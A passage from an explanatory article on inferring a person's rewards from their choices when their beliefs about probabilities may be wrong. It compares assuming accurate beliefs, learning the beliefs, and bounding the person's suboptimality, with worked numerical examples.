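One kind of evidence that Lazzati and Metelli allow could protect against this. The observer assumes only that the person's policy earns within some amount $t$ of the best possible reward, without having to explain the shortfall. The person in the example loses 0.17 in reward per choice on average. If $t$ is 0.2, the possible values run from 0.76 to 4.85, which includes the true value, but if $t$ is 0.1, they run from 1.63 to 3.67, which excludes it. The observer therefore needs to know how much reward the person's mistakes could lose, but not what the person believes.

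### Which approach to use

Assuming that people's beliefs are accurate is the simplest approach, and it is reasonable when they have had a lot of feedback and the outcomes are not rare. It is also safer when the observer only wants to predict or imitate the person in the same situation, since even the value of 4 predicts their choices perfectly there. In some tasks the mistake hardly affects the result, as with the overconfident planners in Shah and colleagues' mazes.

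Learning a person's beliefs is worthwhile if the observer can measure them more accurately than the person knows the real odds. Suppose the observer records 100 choices involving a prize known to be worth 1, and can then estimate the person's believed chance of getting it with a standard error of about 0.2. If the person believes the chance is 80%, an error of 0.2 in either direction would lead the observer to infer that a second prize, also truly worth 1, is worth between 0.8 and 1.33. Assuming the person's beliefs are accurate would give a value of 4.

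If the person believes the chance is 25%, an observer who assumes accurate beliefs would infer a value of 1.25, while one who uses the learned belief could infer anything from 0.56 to 5. Reducing the standard error of the learned belief to 0.05, the size of the person's mistake, would take about 1,600 choices. Higher stakes would greatly reduce that number. With a known prize worth 10 and a sure reward about as attractive as trying for it, 16 choices would be enough, provided the person follows the same softmax rule when more is at stake.

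Another NIPS reviewer thought that learning rewards this way would rarely be useful, because it needs someone who is willing to demonstrate several tasks and whose internal model is significantly wrong. These conditions do limit the two-stage method, which suits a training course or a game, where the organiser can set the goals first and watch people pursue their own later. An economist studying old records of restaurant openings can't ask Burger King to pursue a different goal, so they need an assumption about where the company's beliefs were accurate.

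If the observer can neither trust the beliefs nor measure them, it is most honest to report a range of estimates, which also shows whether more evidence is worth collecting. The best evidence to add is often a choice that does not depend on the doubtful belief. In the one-step example, the observer could let the person choose between the prize, guaranteed, and the sure 0.5. A hundred such choices would put the prize's value at about 1, with a standard error of 0.2, whatever the person believes about their chances of winning it.
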